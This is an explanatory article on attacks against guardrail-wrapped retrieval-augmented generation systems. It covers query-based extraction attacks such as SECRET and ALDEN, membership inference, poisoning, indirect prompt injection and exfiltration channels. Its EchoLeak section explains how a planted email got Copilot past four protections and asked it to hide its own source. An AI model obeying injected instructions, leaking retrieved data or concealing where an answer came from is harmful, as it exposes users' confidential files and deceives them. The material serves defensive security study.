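# Security risks of guardrail-wrapped retrieval-augmented generation over sensitive documents

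## How a guarded RAG system works and who can attack it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents outside its training data. For each question, software searches a document collection and adds the passages that seem most closely related to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) traces the standard design to Lewis and colleagues, who combined a trained passage retriever with a text-generating model. Operators like RAG because they can add or correct a document without retraining anything, and because the system can point to the passage behind a statement.

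Many organisations now run RAG over material they would never publish, such as personnel records, patient dialogues, legal files and internal email. Files that used to be behind folder permissions are now also in a search index, and the system can add part of a file to the prompt for any question that resembles it. Operators add guardrails to keep some control over this. Guardrails are checks outside the answering model's weights that block, edit or constrain queries, retrieved passages or answers.

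### One query through plain RAG

In a hypothetical company, staff share an assistant that indexes HR files, supplier contracts and email. An HR adviser may open personnel files and a buyer in the purchasing department may open contracts, but neither may open both. Each may read their own mailbox but nobody else's.

The buyer asks why a March delivery was late. Suppose the company uses plain RAG, which retrieves text passages by their similarity to the query and has no graph or trained self-checking. The system works in five steps, and the first two happen before any query.

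1. **Chunking.** Indexing software cuts every document into passages, or chunks. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, for example, grouped Wikipedia paragraphs into passages of at least 1,000 characters.
2. **Embedding.** An embedding model, e, turns each chunk into a vector: a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A database called a vector store holds these vectors, typically with the text of each chunk beside them.
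3. **Top-k retrieval.** The embedding model turns the query q into a vector too. The retriever compares it with the vector of each chunk d, commonly by cosine similarity, sim(q, d) = e(q)·e(d) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(d)‖), and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. She and colleagues used k = 5 in their main tests.
4. **Prompt assembly.** Software joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the k chunks and the question into a single text.
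5. **Answer.** The language model reads that text and writes a response.

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compress all this into one line, which in slightly adapted notation reads:

r = LLM(q, C(q))

Here r is the response and C(q) is the retrieved context, the passages or records the system places in the prompt for that query.

For the late delivery, C(q) might contain an apologetic email from the supplier to the buyer, the penalty clause from the contract, and a paragraph from a disciplinary letter to the warehouse supervisor who forgot to book the unloading bay. The disciplinary letter explains the delay best, but the buyer has no right to read it.

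The similarity score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the chunk, not on who is asking, so it doesn't restrict who can retrieve a sensitive chunk. Chunking can make this worse by separating a paragraph on page three from the word "confidential" on page one. Top-k retrieval also returns k chunks even when none fits the question well, unless the operator sets a minimum score.

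The obvious fix is to narrow the collection before the search. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) takes the top-k results only from the user's own private store and a public one. If an operator omits this permission filtering or lets it go out of date, the assistant becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide access that acts for someone with less. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration of this in Copilot for Microsoft 365, where a RAG workflow exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted.

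Two other designs change different parts of this pipeline. GraphRAG changes the index. A language model first extracts entities (people, firms, projects) and the relations between them, and the system retrieves from the resulting graph. In the late-delivery example, C(q) might then contain a record linking the supervisor to a disciplinary case, often with some of the source text.

Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to retrieve and to grade both the retrieved passages and its own answer. The model outputs each judgement as a special token. These checks are not guardrails in the sense above, because the same weights produce the answer and the grades.

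### Where a guardrail can sit

An operator can put a guardrail on the query, on the retrieved context, in the system prompt or on the answer. *Guardrail Types*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, covers three of these positions, which it calls input, retrieval and output rails. It also lists rails that steer a conversation and rails that check calls to outside tools. NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common.

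| Position | What the guardrail receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The user's question | The retrieved context and the answer |
| Retrieved context | The chunks, before the model reads them | The answer |
| System prompt | Nothing; it is text that the model reads along with everything else | Any means of enforcement outside the model |
| Answer | The finished answer, usually with the question | In the usual set-up, the retrieved context |

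According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can reject a query or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. She et al. write the usual arrangement as two functions, neither of which receives the documents. An input guardrail labels the query x as safe or unsafe, and an output guardrail labels the pair (x, y) of query and response.

The buyer's question is harmless, and a reply that the delivery was late because nobody had booked the unloading bay also looks harmless. Neither contains anything that a filter for dangerous content is meant to stop. A filter for personal data might remove the supervisor's name, but it would also remove it for the HR adviser, who is entitled to see it, because the filter does not receive the source of the sentence or the reader's permissions.

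A guardrail on the retrieved context is better placed, since it can drop a chunk before the model reads it. Whether it drops the right chunk depends on what it tests for. A check for malicious text, for example, would let through a disciplinary letter that the user isn't authorized to read, because the letter contains nothing suspicious.

The system prompt differs from the other guardrails because no separate program enforces its rules. The model reads a prohibition there as part of the same text that holds the user's question and the retrieved chunks, and how it weighs the prohibition against the rest depends on its training. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) added sentences to the system prompt of Microsoft GraphRAG, the best-known GraphRAG software, forbidding the model to disclose retrieved tables verbatim or to reveal entities, relations and how they connect.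 In their tests, this wording led the model to refuse most blunt requests to dump the context.

### Instructions and data in one text

In older software, engineers learned to keep commands and data apart. If a web form pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can write commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection. Engineers prevent it by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input.

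Language models offer no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, and does this in the same way for the operator's sentences and a stranger's. For example, if a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may obey. This attack, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document the system gives it, is called indirect prompt injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection.

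Three independent researchers have tried to turn that suspicion into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a vector by one function, wherever the token came from. The word "please" in the system prompt and the word "please" in a supplier's email begin as the same vector. Now let an ideal observer look at one of the model's internal representations and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

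P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At TV = 0.9 the ideal observer still errs 5% of the time, and only at TV = 1 does the error vanish. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

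The result is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The overlap is a fact for the raw token vectors, but Pant and colleagues only assume it deeper in the network, where position and surrounding text have shaped the representations. They also exempt designs that impose the separation from outside, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an external policy engine that authorises tool calls. Even if an ideal observer has a nonzero error, how often real attacks work against real models has to be measured. The theorem is therefore little more than a reason to distrust any promise of complete protection from inside the model.

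Operators can wrap retrieved text in markers, label it as untrusted or warn the model about it. David C acknowledges that such marking makes injection harder. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

These failures can happen without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) traces real failures to benign text that looks like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces. The company's email archive is a particularly bad case because much of it consists of requests between colleagues, such as "forward this", "approve that" or "ignore my last message".

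### Three kinds of access

Most disagreements about how exposed a RAG system is turn out to be disagreements about who the attacker is. Access separates the cases best.

**An authorised user who only asks questions** sends queries through the normal interface and reads the answers. Song and colleagues include in this group a malicious insider, an outsider with stolen credentials, and an external customer with a legitimate account. The attacker in their study starts with only a rough idea of the domain and the name of the target, and sends only a few dozen queries per target to avoid setting off anomaly detection.

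Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, also distinguish attackers who know nothing about the collection from those who already hold part of it or outputs from it. This matters in practice because a buyer who has heard a rumour about the warehouse supervisor can ask much more specific questions than a stranger.

**An outsider who can get a document into the index** has what Tran and colleagues call insert-only access, meaning the attacker can add text to the collection but cannot read or delete what is there. This is easy at the company because the assistant indexes email and anyone can email an employee. A job applicant's CV or a supplier's draft annex would also work. But the planted document does nothing until an employee asks a question for which it ranks among the top k, and the attacker may never see the answer.

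**Someone who can reach or replace a component** might be an administrator, or an intruder who has copied the vector store. Zhou and colleagues encrypt both the chunks and their vectors to protect against an adversary who can read everything in persistent storage. Without encryption, anyone who can read a store that keeps text beside vectors can read the documents directly. No query passes through the pipeline, so guardrails at the four positions never run.

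An attacker can also replace a component, which is subtler than reading one. Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, in which the attacker trains a compromised retriever that returns evidence the attacker controls when a query contains a particular trigger. An employee who uses the trigger then gets an answer based on that evidence, even though the language model is unmodified.

### What the attackers want

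An attacker's simplest goal is to obtain text from the documents, such as the wording of a disciplinary letter or the prices in a contract. In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a series of queries and tries to recover the contents of the private collection from the answers. The attacker needs only the access an authorised user has.

Sometimes the connections between entities are more valuable to an attacker than the documents' wording. Song and colleagues represent each connection as a triple of source, relation type and destination, and give examples such as which employee owns a critical service or has authority to approve a sensitive action. An attacker could learn who approves payments at the company, and therefore whom to impersonate, without reading a complete document.

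Just knowing that a file exists can be damaging. Someone who learns that the collection contains a disciplinary letter about a supervisor learns that the supervisor has been in trouble, even without reading the letter. Membership inference means working out from the system's answers whether a document is in the collection. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from extraction, which recovers a document's content. Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the collection. The attacker sends a query, receives the answer and the chosen document, and guesses whether the document is in the collection. The system protects membership if, for every possible document, no feasible attacker does more than negligibly better than 50%. This standard is hard to meet because a RAG system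 is designed to answer differently when it has a relevant document.

An attacker may instead want the assistant to give a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier. Adding false or misleading documents for this purpose is called poisoning. An outsider with insert-only access can attempt it, as can anyone who controls the retriever.

The last goal is to have data sent outside. An outsider who cannot query the assistant can plant an email with hidden instructions and wait for an employee's question to retrieve it. When the HR adviser asks such a question, the prompt may contain both the planted email and personnel files she is entitled to read, even though permission filtering has worked correctly. For the attack to succeed, the assistant also needs a way to send the data out, such as a messaging tool. An assistant that can only display text to its user gives the attacker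 far fewer ways to extract data.

### How researchers score an attack

Researchers usually measure planted-document attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted queries on which an attack achieves its stated goal. One team may count a success only when the model gives the exact false answer the attacker chose, while another may count any departure from the user's request, so two rates of 80% can describe very different dangers. The rate also leaves out queries the attacker did not target.

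Researchers use precision and recall to measure attacks that recover a set of items. Suppose the company's graph holds 20 relations around the supervisor, and an attacker reconstructs 16, of which 12 are real. Precision, the share of recovered items that are correct, is 12/16, or 75%. Recall, the share of real items recovered, is 12/20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60), or about 66.7 out of 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so an attacker can't get a high F1 by guessing wildly or by reporting only one near-certain item.

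F1 depends on what counts as correct. Song and colleagues score each attack under two rules. The stricter rule requires the right pair of entities and the right relation type, while the looser rule requires only the right pair. An attacker who finds that the supervisor and a manager are connected, but reports that one "emailed" the other when the record says "disciplined", scores only under the looser rule.

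Leakage percentages also depend on the denominator. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of *retrieved* entities or relations that appear in the answer, averaged over queries, whereas Song and colleagues compute recall against all the target's relations in the graph. On the first measure, a system could have 90% leakage even if most of the collection never entered a prompt.

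## Extracting confidential documents by asking questions

A user with an ordinary account can copy much of a RAG collection because the system normally returns its contents, a few chunks at a time. The operator may want it to quote a contract clause in an answer, but three hundred answers that draw on different chunks can together reproduce the contract archive. Plain RAG does not track how much each user has already received.

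Permission filtering limits the loss to documents the user may open, but there can be many of these. A manufacturer may let any customer ask about any page of its repair manuals but not want a competitor to copy the whole set. At the company with the shared assistant, an intruder with the HR adviser's password could learn what is in the personnel files by asking the assistant questions, without opening any of them.

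He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, give a formal test of success for an extraction attack. A document d counts as extracted if some response r satisfies

dist(d, φ(r)) ≤ τ

Here φ extracts the copied text from the response. The distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. He and colleagues set τ = 0.1, so roughly one character in ten may differ. An accurate paraphrase usually doesn't count under this rule, which matters for several results below.

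### Two jobs for one query

An extraction query has to make the retriever return documents the attacker hasn't seen and get the language model to write them out. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each query into an information part and a command part. The information part moves the query's vector towards some region of the collection, and the command part tells the model what to do with the retrieved documents.

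The two parts of the query interfere with each other because the retriever embeds both. A long command can pull every query towards the same region of the embedding space and bring back the same chunks. He and colleagues give this as one reason why elaborate jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, work badly here. When they tried two general jailbreak methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither extracted any documents.

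A model may comply with an attacker's queries and still leak nothing. In one test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no rule against disclosure in the system prompt, the model never refused the queries from an earlier attack, yet the attack recovered 0% of the documents. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of a leak, and a useful evaluation has to measure separately whether the system retrieves the documents and whether the model reproduces them.

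### How far 250 queries can reach

Some arithmetic gives a yardstick for the measured results. Suppose the collection holds N = 5,000 chunks and each query returns k = 10 of them at random. A given chunk escapes one query with probability 1 − 10/5,000 = 0.998, and escapes all 250 queries with probability 0.998^250, or about 0.606. If the model reveals every chunk it receives, the expected share of the collection recovered is

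1 − (1 − k/N)^250 ≈ 39%

This is about 1,970 distinct chunks, since roughly 530 of the 2,500 chunks returned are repeats. Without repeats, the attacker would reach 50%. Repeats become more common as the attack goes on, and an attacker drawing at random would need about 1,150 queries to reach 90%.

Refusals and partial answers lower the figure. If the model reveals each returned chunk with probability p, the k in the formula becomes pk. With p = ½, the 39% falls to about 22%.

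Real retrieval isn't random either, and this can matter more. If the attacker's questions retrieve only from 1,000 of the 5,000 chunks, say the personnel files, the same 250 queries recover about 92% of those 1,000, again assuming random draws within the group. That is only 18% of the whole collection, less than half the share recovered in the random case, even though the attacker now has nearly all the personnel files.

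### Fixed requests to repeat the context

The earliest attacks paired a random snippet of public text with a plain request that the model repeat its context. They required no knowledge of the collection and relied on the model following instructions. In tests by He and colleagues, one such attack recovered about 23% of a collection of medical dialogues from systems built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and about 8% from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

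Simple requests have also extracted data outside the laboratory. He et al. cite one team that obtained stored data from 25 deployed custom GPTs (assistants that people build on ChatGPT, often by uploading their own files) with no more than two queries each. They also cite a study that found file leakage in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs. The leaks exposed 3,645 files, including internal bank audit records.

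A single defensive instruction in the system prompt stops most of this extraction. He et al. added a rule that forbids the model from directly disclosing retrieved information and requires it to reject requests to repeat its input. The attack that had recovered 23% from three of the systems then recovered nothing from GPT-4o mini, 1% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8% from DeepSeek-V3.

Whether good instruction-following makes a model leak more or less thus depends on the system prompt. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of their context on command than the smaller open models Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In tests where the system prompt prohibited disclosure, the commercial models usually complied better than DeepSeek-V3.

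### SECRET and adaptive extraction

Adaptive attacks use earlier answers to choose the next query. SECRET, an adaptive attack by He and colleagues, is designed to improve the command and the retrieval together. One language model proposes wordings for the command, and another scores the target's responses. In SECRET's practical settings, this search needed fewer than 16 queries to the target on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

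For retrieval, SECRET exploits the fact that related documents, such as emails about one deal, tend to have nearby embedding vectors. It starts with random public text. Once a document leaks, it sends queries that resemble that document but differ enough to retrieve its neighbours. When these queries stop retrieving new documents, SECRET returns to random text to find another cluster.

He and colleagues tested this on 1,000 records from HealthcareMagic-101, a set of doctor-patient dialogues, and 1,000 from the Enron email archive. Each query returned ten records, so 100 queries would have been enough if no record ever came back twice. They allowed 300. For the medical records, the shares recovered after 300 queries were:

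| Model | SECRET, no defensive rule | Best of five other attacks, no rule | SECRET, with rule | Best of five other attacks, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 11.1% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1% | 27.3% | 48.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 39.2% | 45.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.7% | 44.7% | 49.4% | 17.8% |

The paper's best-known claim is that SECRET extracted 35% of the data from a system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet where other attacks got 0%. Those attacks failed completely only when the defensive rule was in place. Without it, they recovered up to 11% of the medical records and 26% of the emails, while SECRET recovered 33% of the emails. He et al. also write that Claude refused nearly all earlier attacks even without the rule, but their results for that setting show refusal rates between 0% and 45%. The experiment does show that a rule that blocks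 a fixed command can fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording.

SECRET recovered nothing when He and colleagues ran it on the same models without retrieval, which rules out the possibility that the models had simply memorised the two public datasets in training. All four models are older than those in common use in late 2026, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

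Most of the gain came from the wording. On GPT-4o mini with the medical records, a plain command got only refusals. A tuned command with random retrieval text recovered 32.5%, and adding the search through neighbouring documents brought this to 52.2%. (A further refinement reached 54.2%, which is higher than the 45.7% for the same model in the main comparison. He and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

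These results are well below what the random-draw formula predicts. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, the formula gives 95% coverage after 300 queries, but the tuned command with random text reached 32.5%. Accounting for the 7% of queries that the model refused lowers the prediction only to about 94%, so most of the shortfall must come from queries that retrieved the same records again or from copies too loose to count. Wikipedia snippets don't resemble patient dialogues, so they may have kept retrieving the same few dozen records.

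Returning fewer records per query slows the attacker down but doesn't much change the share of documents extracted. He et al. varied k, the number of records returned per query, from 5 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. SECRET still extracted about 30% of the documents in N/k queries, the minimum number that could cover a collection of N documents. The attacker makes twice as many queries at k = 5 as at k = 10, which makes a rate limit more useful, but the smaller k also gives the model less evidence for answering legitimate questions.

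### ALDEN and the topics of a collection

An attacker who knew which topics a collection covered could aim questions at the parts not yet extracted. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates those topics from the system's answers. The attack extracts keywords from each answer, groups them into topics and weights each topic by how often it has come up. For the next query, it chooses topics that are far apart in embedding space and penalises candidates that resemble earlier ones. The query reads like a patient's or employee's question with a command attached.

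Lyu and colleagues sent 250 queries per attack to systems that returned three chunks per query. They tested medical dialogues, Enron emails and synthetic financial documents with Llama2-7B-chat, Qwen2-72B and a model they call ChatGPT-4. In the attacks aimed at personal information, ALDEN recovered between 574 and 711 different chunks, depending on the model and dataset. Its lowest count came on the medical data with Llama2-7B-chat, where the best competing attack recovered 445 different chunks and a fixed-command attack recovered 103. The fixed-command attack leaked 650 chunks in total, but most were repeats.

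The difference was larger for personal details. In the same test, 62% of ALDEN's queries exposed at least one item such as a phone number or email address, while no rival method's rate exceeded 14%. Each query took 20 to 26 seconds on average, so 250 queries take less than two hours. Lyu and colleagues put the cost of the attacker's own language model at about two cents for the whole run.

We can't convert these counts into a share of the collection, because Lyu and colleagues don't give the number of chunks in the index. They also report totals as high as 1,492, although 250 queries at three chunks each can return at most 750. Perhaps their software split some retrieved chunks into several pieces, but they don't say so. The comparison between attacks is more informative than the absolute numbers.

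ALDEN recovered only slightly more when Lyu and colleagues gave it the true distribution of topics in place of its estimate, which suggests that an outsider can learn the outline of a collection from the answers alone. However, they did not test ALDEN against a defensive system prompt, and the same kind of command mostly failed against one in the SECRET experiments. ALDEN's advantage in steering might therefore help little if the model refuses the command.

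### Six attacks under the same tests

Comparing attacks across papers is hard because each team picks its own data, retriever and definition of success. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences on medical dialogues, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon encyclopedia entries. For retrieval they measured

EE^R = different target documents retrieved / all documents retrieved, counting repeats

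A score of 60 out of 100 means that six in ten retrieved documents were new to the attacker. It does not mean that the attacker reached 60% of the collection. Qi and colleagues also measured how closely each answer matched the retrieved text, both in wording and in meaning. Averaged over the four datasets, the retrieval scores were:

| Attack | How it steers retrieval | No defence | Minimum similarity score |
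|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| RandToken | Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| IKEA | Natural questions on promising topics | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| CopyBreak | Text that continues leaked passages, alternating with new topics | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| RandEmb | Tokens chosen to match random points in embedding space | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | Tokens chosen to land far from anything already extracted | 60.9 | 24.0 |

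DGEA leads this table, but He and colleagues report that pushing queries away from known documents did worse than random sampling. The most likely explanation is a difference in access to the target's embedding model. DGEA computes its queries with an embedding model, and Qi and colleagues found that its score dropped sharply when the target used a different one. Its queries are also strings of tokens that no person would write, and a minimum similarity score filters out many of the loosely related documents they retrieve. CopyBreak and IKEA use natural language and performed about as well whether or not they shared the target's embedding model.

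All six attacks improved when Qi and colleagues also made each query differ from the attacker's earlier queries. RandEmb's score rose from 56.9 to 71.8 and IKEA's from 24.5 to 35.5. At most, the published versions avoided documents already seen, and none checked whether a new query nearly repeated an earlier one. The original scores therefore probably understate what a careful attacker could do.

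Tran and colleagues cite an attack with a leakage success rate of up to 94%, but it requires more access than asking questions does. The attacker tampers with the system during fine-tuning so that a trigger makes it disclose retrieved documents.

### Questions that look ordinary

An attacker using IKEA starts with a list of topics likely to appear in the collection and asks natural questions about them, with no command to copy anything. The attacker then favours topics close to those that drew informative answers. At the company, an attacker might ask questions that could come from a new employee: how it handles missed deliveries, then who is responsible for the unloading bay, then what happens to staff who forget to book it.

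IKEA's questions show few signs of malicious intent for checks to detect. In the benchmark, a language model that screened queries blocked most of the command-based attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. A system prompt against disclosure also had less effect on IKEA than on the command-based attacks, since the model was only answering questions.

The drawback for the attacker is that IKEA recovers little of the documents' exact wording. In an additional test on Vietnamese medical data, answers to the random-token attack scored 100 for similarity of wording to the retrieved text, a complete match, while answers to IKEA scored 2. On Chinese medical data the scores were 61 and 0.2. This makes IKEA nearly useless for republishing a copyrighted manual, but a paraphrase is enough to learn why the warehouse supervisor received a warning.

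Its success rate also doesn't measure whether the person asking should have had the information, and the harm depends on that. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if another model judges the answer informative and the retriever has returned at least one document from the target set. When the target is the whole collection, any employee's query that gets a useful answer meets both conditions, so a high rate shows that the assistant works.

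Some operators have a second model summarise the retrieved documents before the answering model sees them. Studies disagree about how well this prevents leaks, again because they differ on what counts as a leak. Summaries remove wording more reliably than they remove names and diagnoses. In He and colleagues' tests on medical records, they cut SECRET's near-verbatim extraction from 45.5% to 0%, but what the attacker received still had a semantic similarity of 0.911 to the originals, where identical text scores 1. Ordinary answers also got worse, and a judging model preferred the version with summaries only 19.6% of the time. Lyu and colleagues, who counted leaked chunks and personal details, found that summaries didn't substantially reduce ALDEN's yield.

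Minimum similarity scores also block some legitimate retrieval along with attacks. With cosine thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7, Qi and colleagues cut retrieval by nearly all the attacks to almost zero, but the retriever also missed much of what legitimate questions needed. When He and colleagues set a maximum distance of 0.85, it blocked about half the relevant documents, and SECRET still extracted 24.6% in its first 100 queries. For vectors of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.64, which is within the range that stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. Embedding models distribute their scores differently, so a threshold that works for one retriever may do little for another.

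Mixing public documents into the private collection gives only limited protection. SECRET recovered 44.2% of the medical records when the collection contained one Wikipedia document for every five records, and still recovered 33.5% when it contained one for every record. Once a private record has leaked, SECRET searches among its neighbours, few of which are Wikipedia articles.

### Confirming that a document exists

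In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate document or knows a good deal about it. An attacker who has a copy of a patient's dialogue with a doctor may learn little from the text, but finding it in an addiction clinic's files reveals where the patient sought treatment.

The attacks work because retrieving a document changes the assistant's answer. In the crudest version, the attacker asks the assistant directly whether a passage appears in its context. Tran et al. describe black-box versions in which the attacker hides some words of the candidate document and tests whether the assistant can restore them, or checks how closely a response resembles the candidate. An attacker who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its words has a much stronger signal. In a stealthier version described by He et al., the attacker asks natural questions that the candidate document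 would answer and checks whether the assistant gets them right.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the candidate document is in the database, because the model may have learned the fact in training or drawn it from a similar document. Tran and colleagues note that a response's resemblance to the candidate doesn't directly show membership. One remedy they describe is to compare the response with that of a reference RAG system, to separate the document's effect from how easy the question was. The attacker would do best to ask about details that appear nowhere else, such as an invoice number or an unusual combination of symptoms. Standard letters and contract templates are hard to test, since a near-identical document for another person could produce the same answer.

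False alarms also matter more than a test's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose a test detects 90% of documents in the collection and wrongly flags 10% of those outside it. If the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that the document was in the collection, a positive result raises this to 90%. If the attacker is trying names from a long list and only one in a hundred has a file, a positive result is right only about 8% of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises this to about 48%. The test is therefore most dangerous when used by someone with a well-founded suspicion, such as a colleague who has already heard the rumour about the warehouse supervisor.

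## Instructions and false statements planted in documents

An outsider can change a RAG system's answers without sending it a query. At the company, an email to any employee is enough. Other organisations also index shared folders, support tickets and web pages. A contractor can upload a file to a shared folder, any customer can open a ticket, and a website's owner controls every page the indexing software copies from it. In each case, the outsider's text ends up in the same index as the organisation's confidential files.

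Microsoft (2025), describing how it defends its own products, notes that even a plain text file can carry an attack. An attacker can also hide the planted text from human readers, for example by making it white on a white background. Software that extracts text from a document usually ignores colour, so it still extracts the hidden text.

### Two conditions for success

An attack succeeds if the retriever returns the planted text for a victim's query and the model acts on it. If the retriever returns it with probability h, and the model then acts on it with probability a, the attack succeeds on each query with probability h × a.

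Even a small h can be enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which question triggers the attack. Suppose the HR adviser asks the assistant 20 questions a day, the system retrieves a planted email for 1% of them, and the model acts on it half the time. Each question has a 0.5% chance of a successful attack, so over two working weeks, or 200 questions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. This assumes the questions are independent, which is only approximately true when one person asks them all. Getting the assistant to give a false answer to one particular question is harder, because the planted text has to rank highly for that question.

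The two main attacks differ in how the model has to treat the planted text. In indirect prompt injection, the model has to treat it as an instruction, and the attacker usually wants an action or a disclosure. In poisoning, the model only has to accept the text as evidence, and the attacker wants a false answer. A forged contract annex that lists the wrong bank account for a supplier can produce one without containing any instructions, because RAG is designed to answer from the documents it retrieves.

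Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop injection but not poisoning. The two attacks overlap, since an attacker can also instruct a model to give a false answer, and Tran and colleagues list injection among the ways to cause a targeted error. But a filter that looks for commands would miss the forged annex, which contains none.

### From a planted email to an outside server

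To steal data by injection, an attacker also needs confidential material in the same prompt as the planted text and a way to get that material out.

Suppose the HR adviser asks how long an employee has been off sick. The retriever returns four chunks from the employee's file and one from an outsider's email that appears to be about sick-leave rules, and the adviser is allowed to read all five. If the model follows an instruction in the email chunk, it can copy details from the employee's file into something that leaves the company.

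Microsoft describes four channels that researchers have demonstrated against various systems:

| Channel | How the data leaves | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The answer includes an image whose web address contains the data, and the browser requests it from the attacker's server | Nothing |
| Link | The answer includes a link whose address contains the data | Click it |
| Tool call | The assistant writes the data somewhere the attacker can read, such as a public code repository | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval |
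| Covert channel | The attacker observes whether the assistant has called a tool | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval |

In the image channel, the browser requests a picture from a server, which can log the full address. This channel is the easiest to overlook because displaying a picture doesn't seem like sending a message. The covert channel is much slower because each observation gives the attacker one bit, so a six-digit login code takes about 20 observations (2^20 is just over a million).

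Injection can also cause harm without leaking data. In an example from Microsoft, an assistant that can send email is tricked into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. This kind of theft requires all three. A RAG assistant over company email has the first two by design, so preventing theft depends largely on whether the operator blocks the third.

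### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The researchers' own account is Itay Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

Copilot is a RAG assistant that can retrieve from a user's mailbox, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. According to Ravia, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. Only employees could query it, but anyone could send an employee an email. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved their email in response to a later question. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested automatically.

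The attack had to get past four protections:

| Protection | Purpose | How EchoLeak got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious instructions from reaching the model | The instructions read like a request to the email's human recipient |
| Link redaction | Remove links to outside websites from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| Content security policy | Restrict the sites from which the browser may load images | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |
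| Source references | Show the user which documents lie behind an answer | The email also asked for no mention of itself |

The researchers built the chain in stages. Their first version needed the employee to click a link. Switching to an image removed the need for a click, but the browser's content security policy blocked the request. They then routed the request through SharePoint, which worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and finally through Teams, which needed no invitation.

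The four failures aren't equally hard to repair. The link filter had a gap in its rules, and the browser policy approved a service that could relay requests elsewhere. Both are familiar kinds of web security bug that engineers can fix once they know about them. The classifier had a harder task, because colleagues routinely email each other requests to collect project files. Ravia considers an attack email worded this way inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

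"Zero-click" is an accurate name, but the attack still depends on how the victim uses Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, and the victim's question must retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email covering many office topics, so that different chunks would match different questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. EchoLeak therefore shows that the whole attack path worked in a real product, but Ravia gives no success rate.

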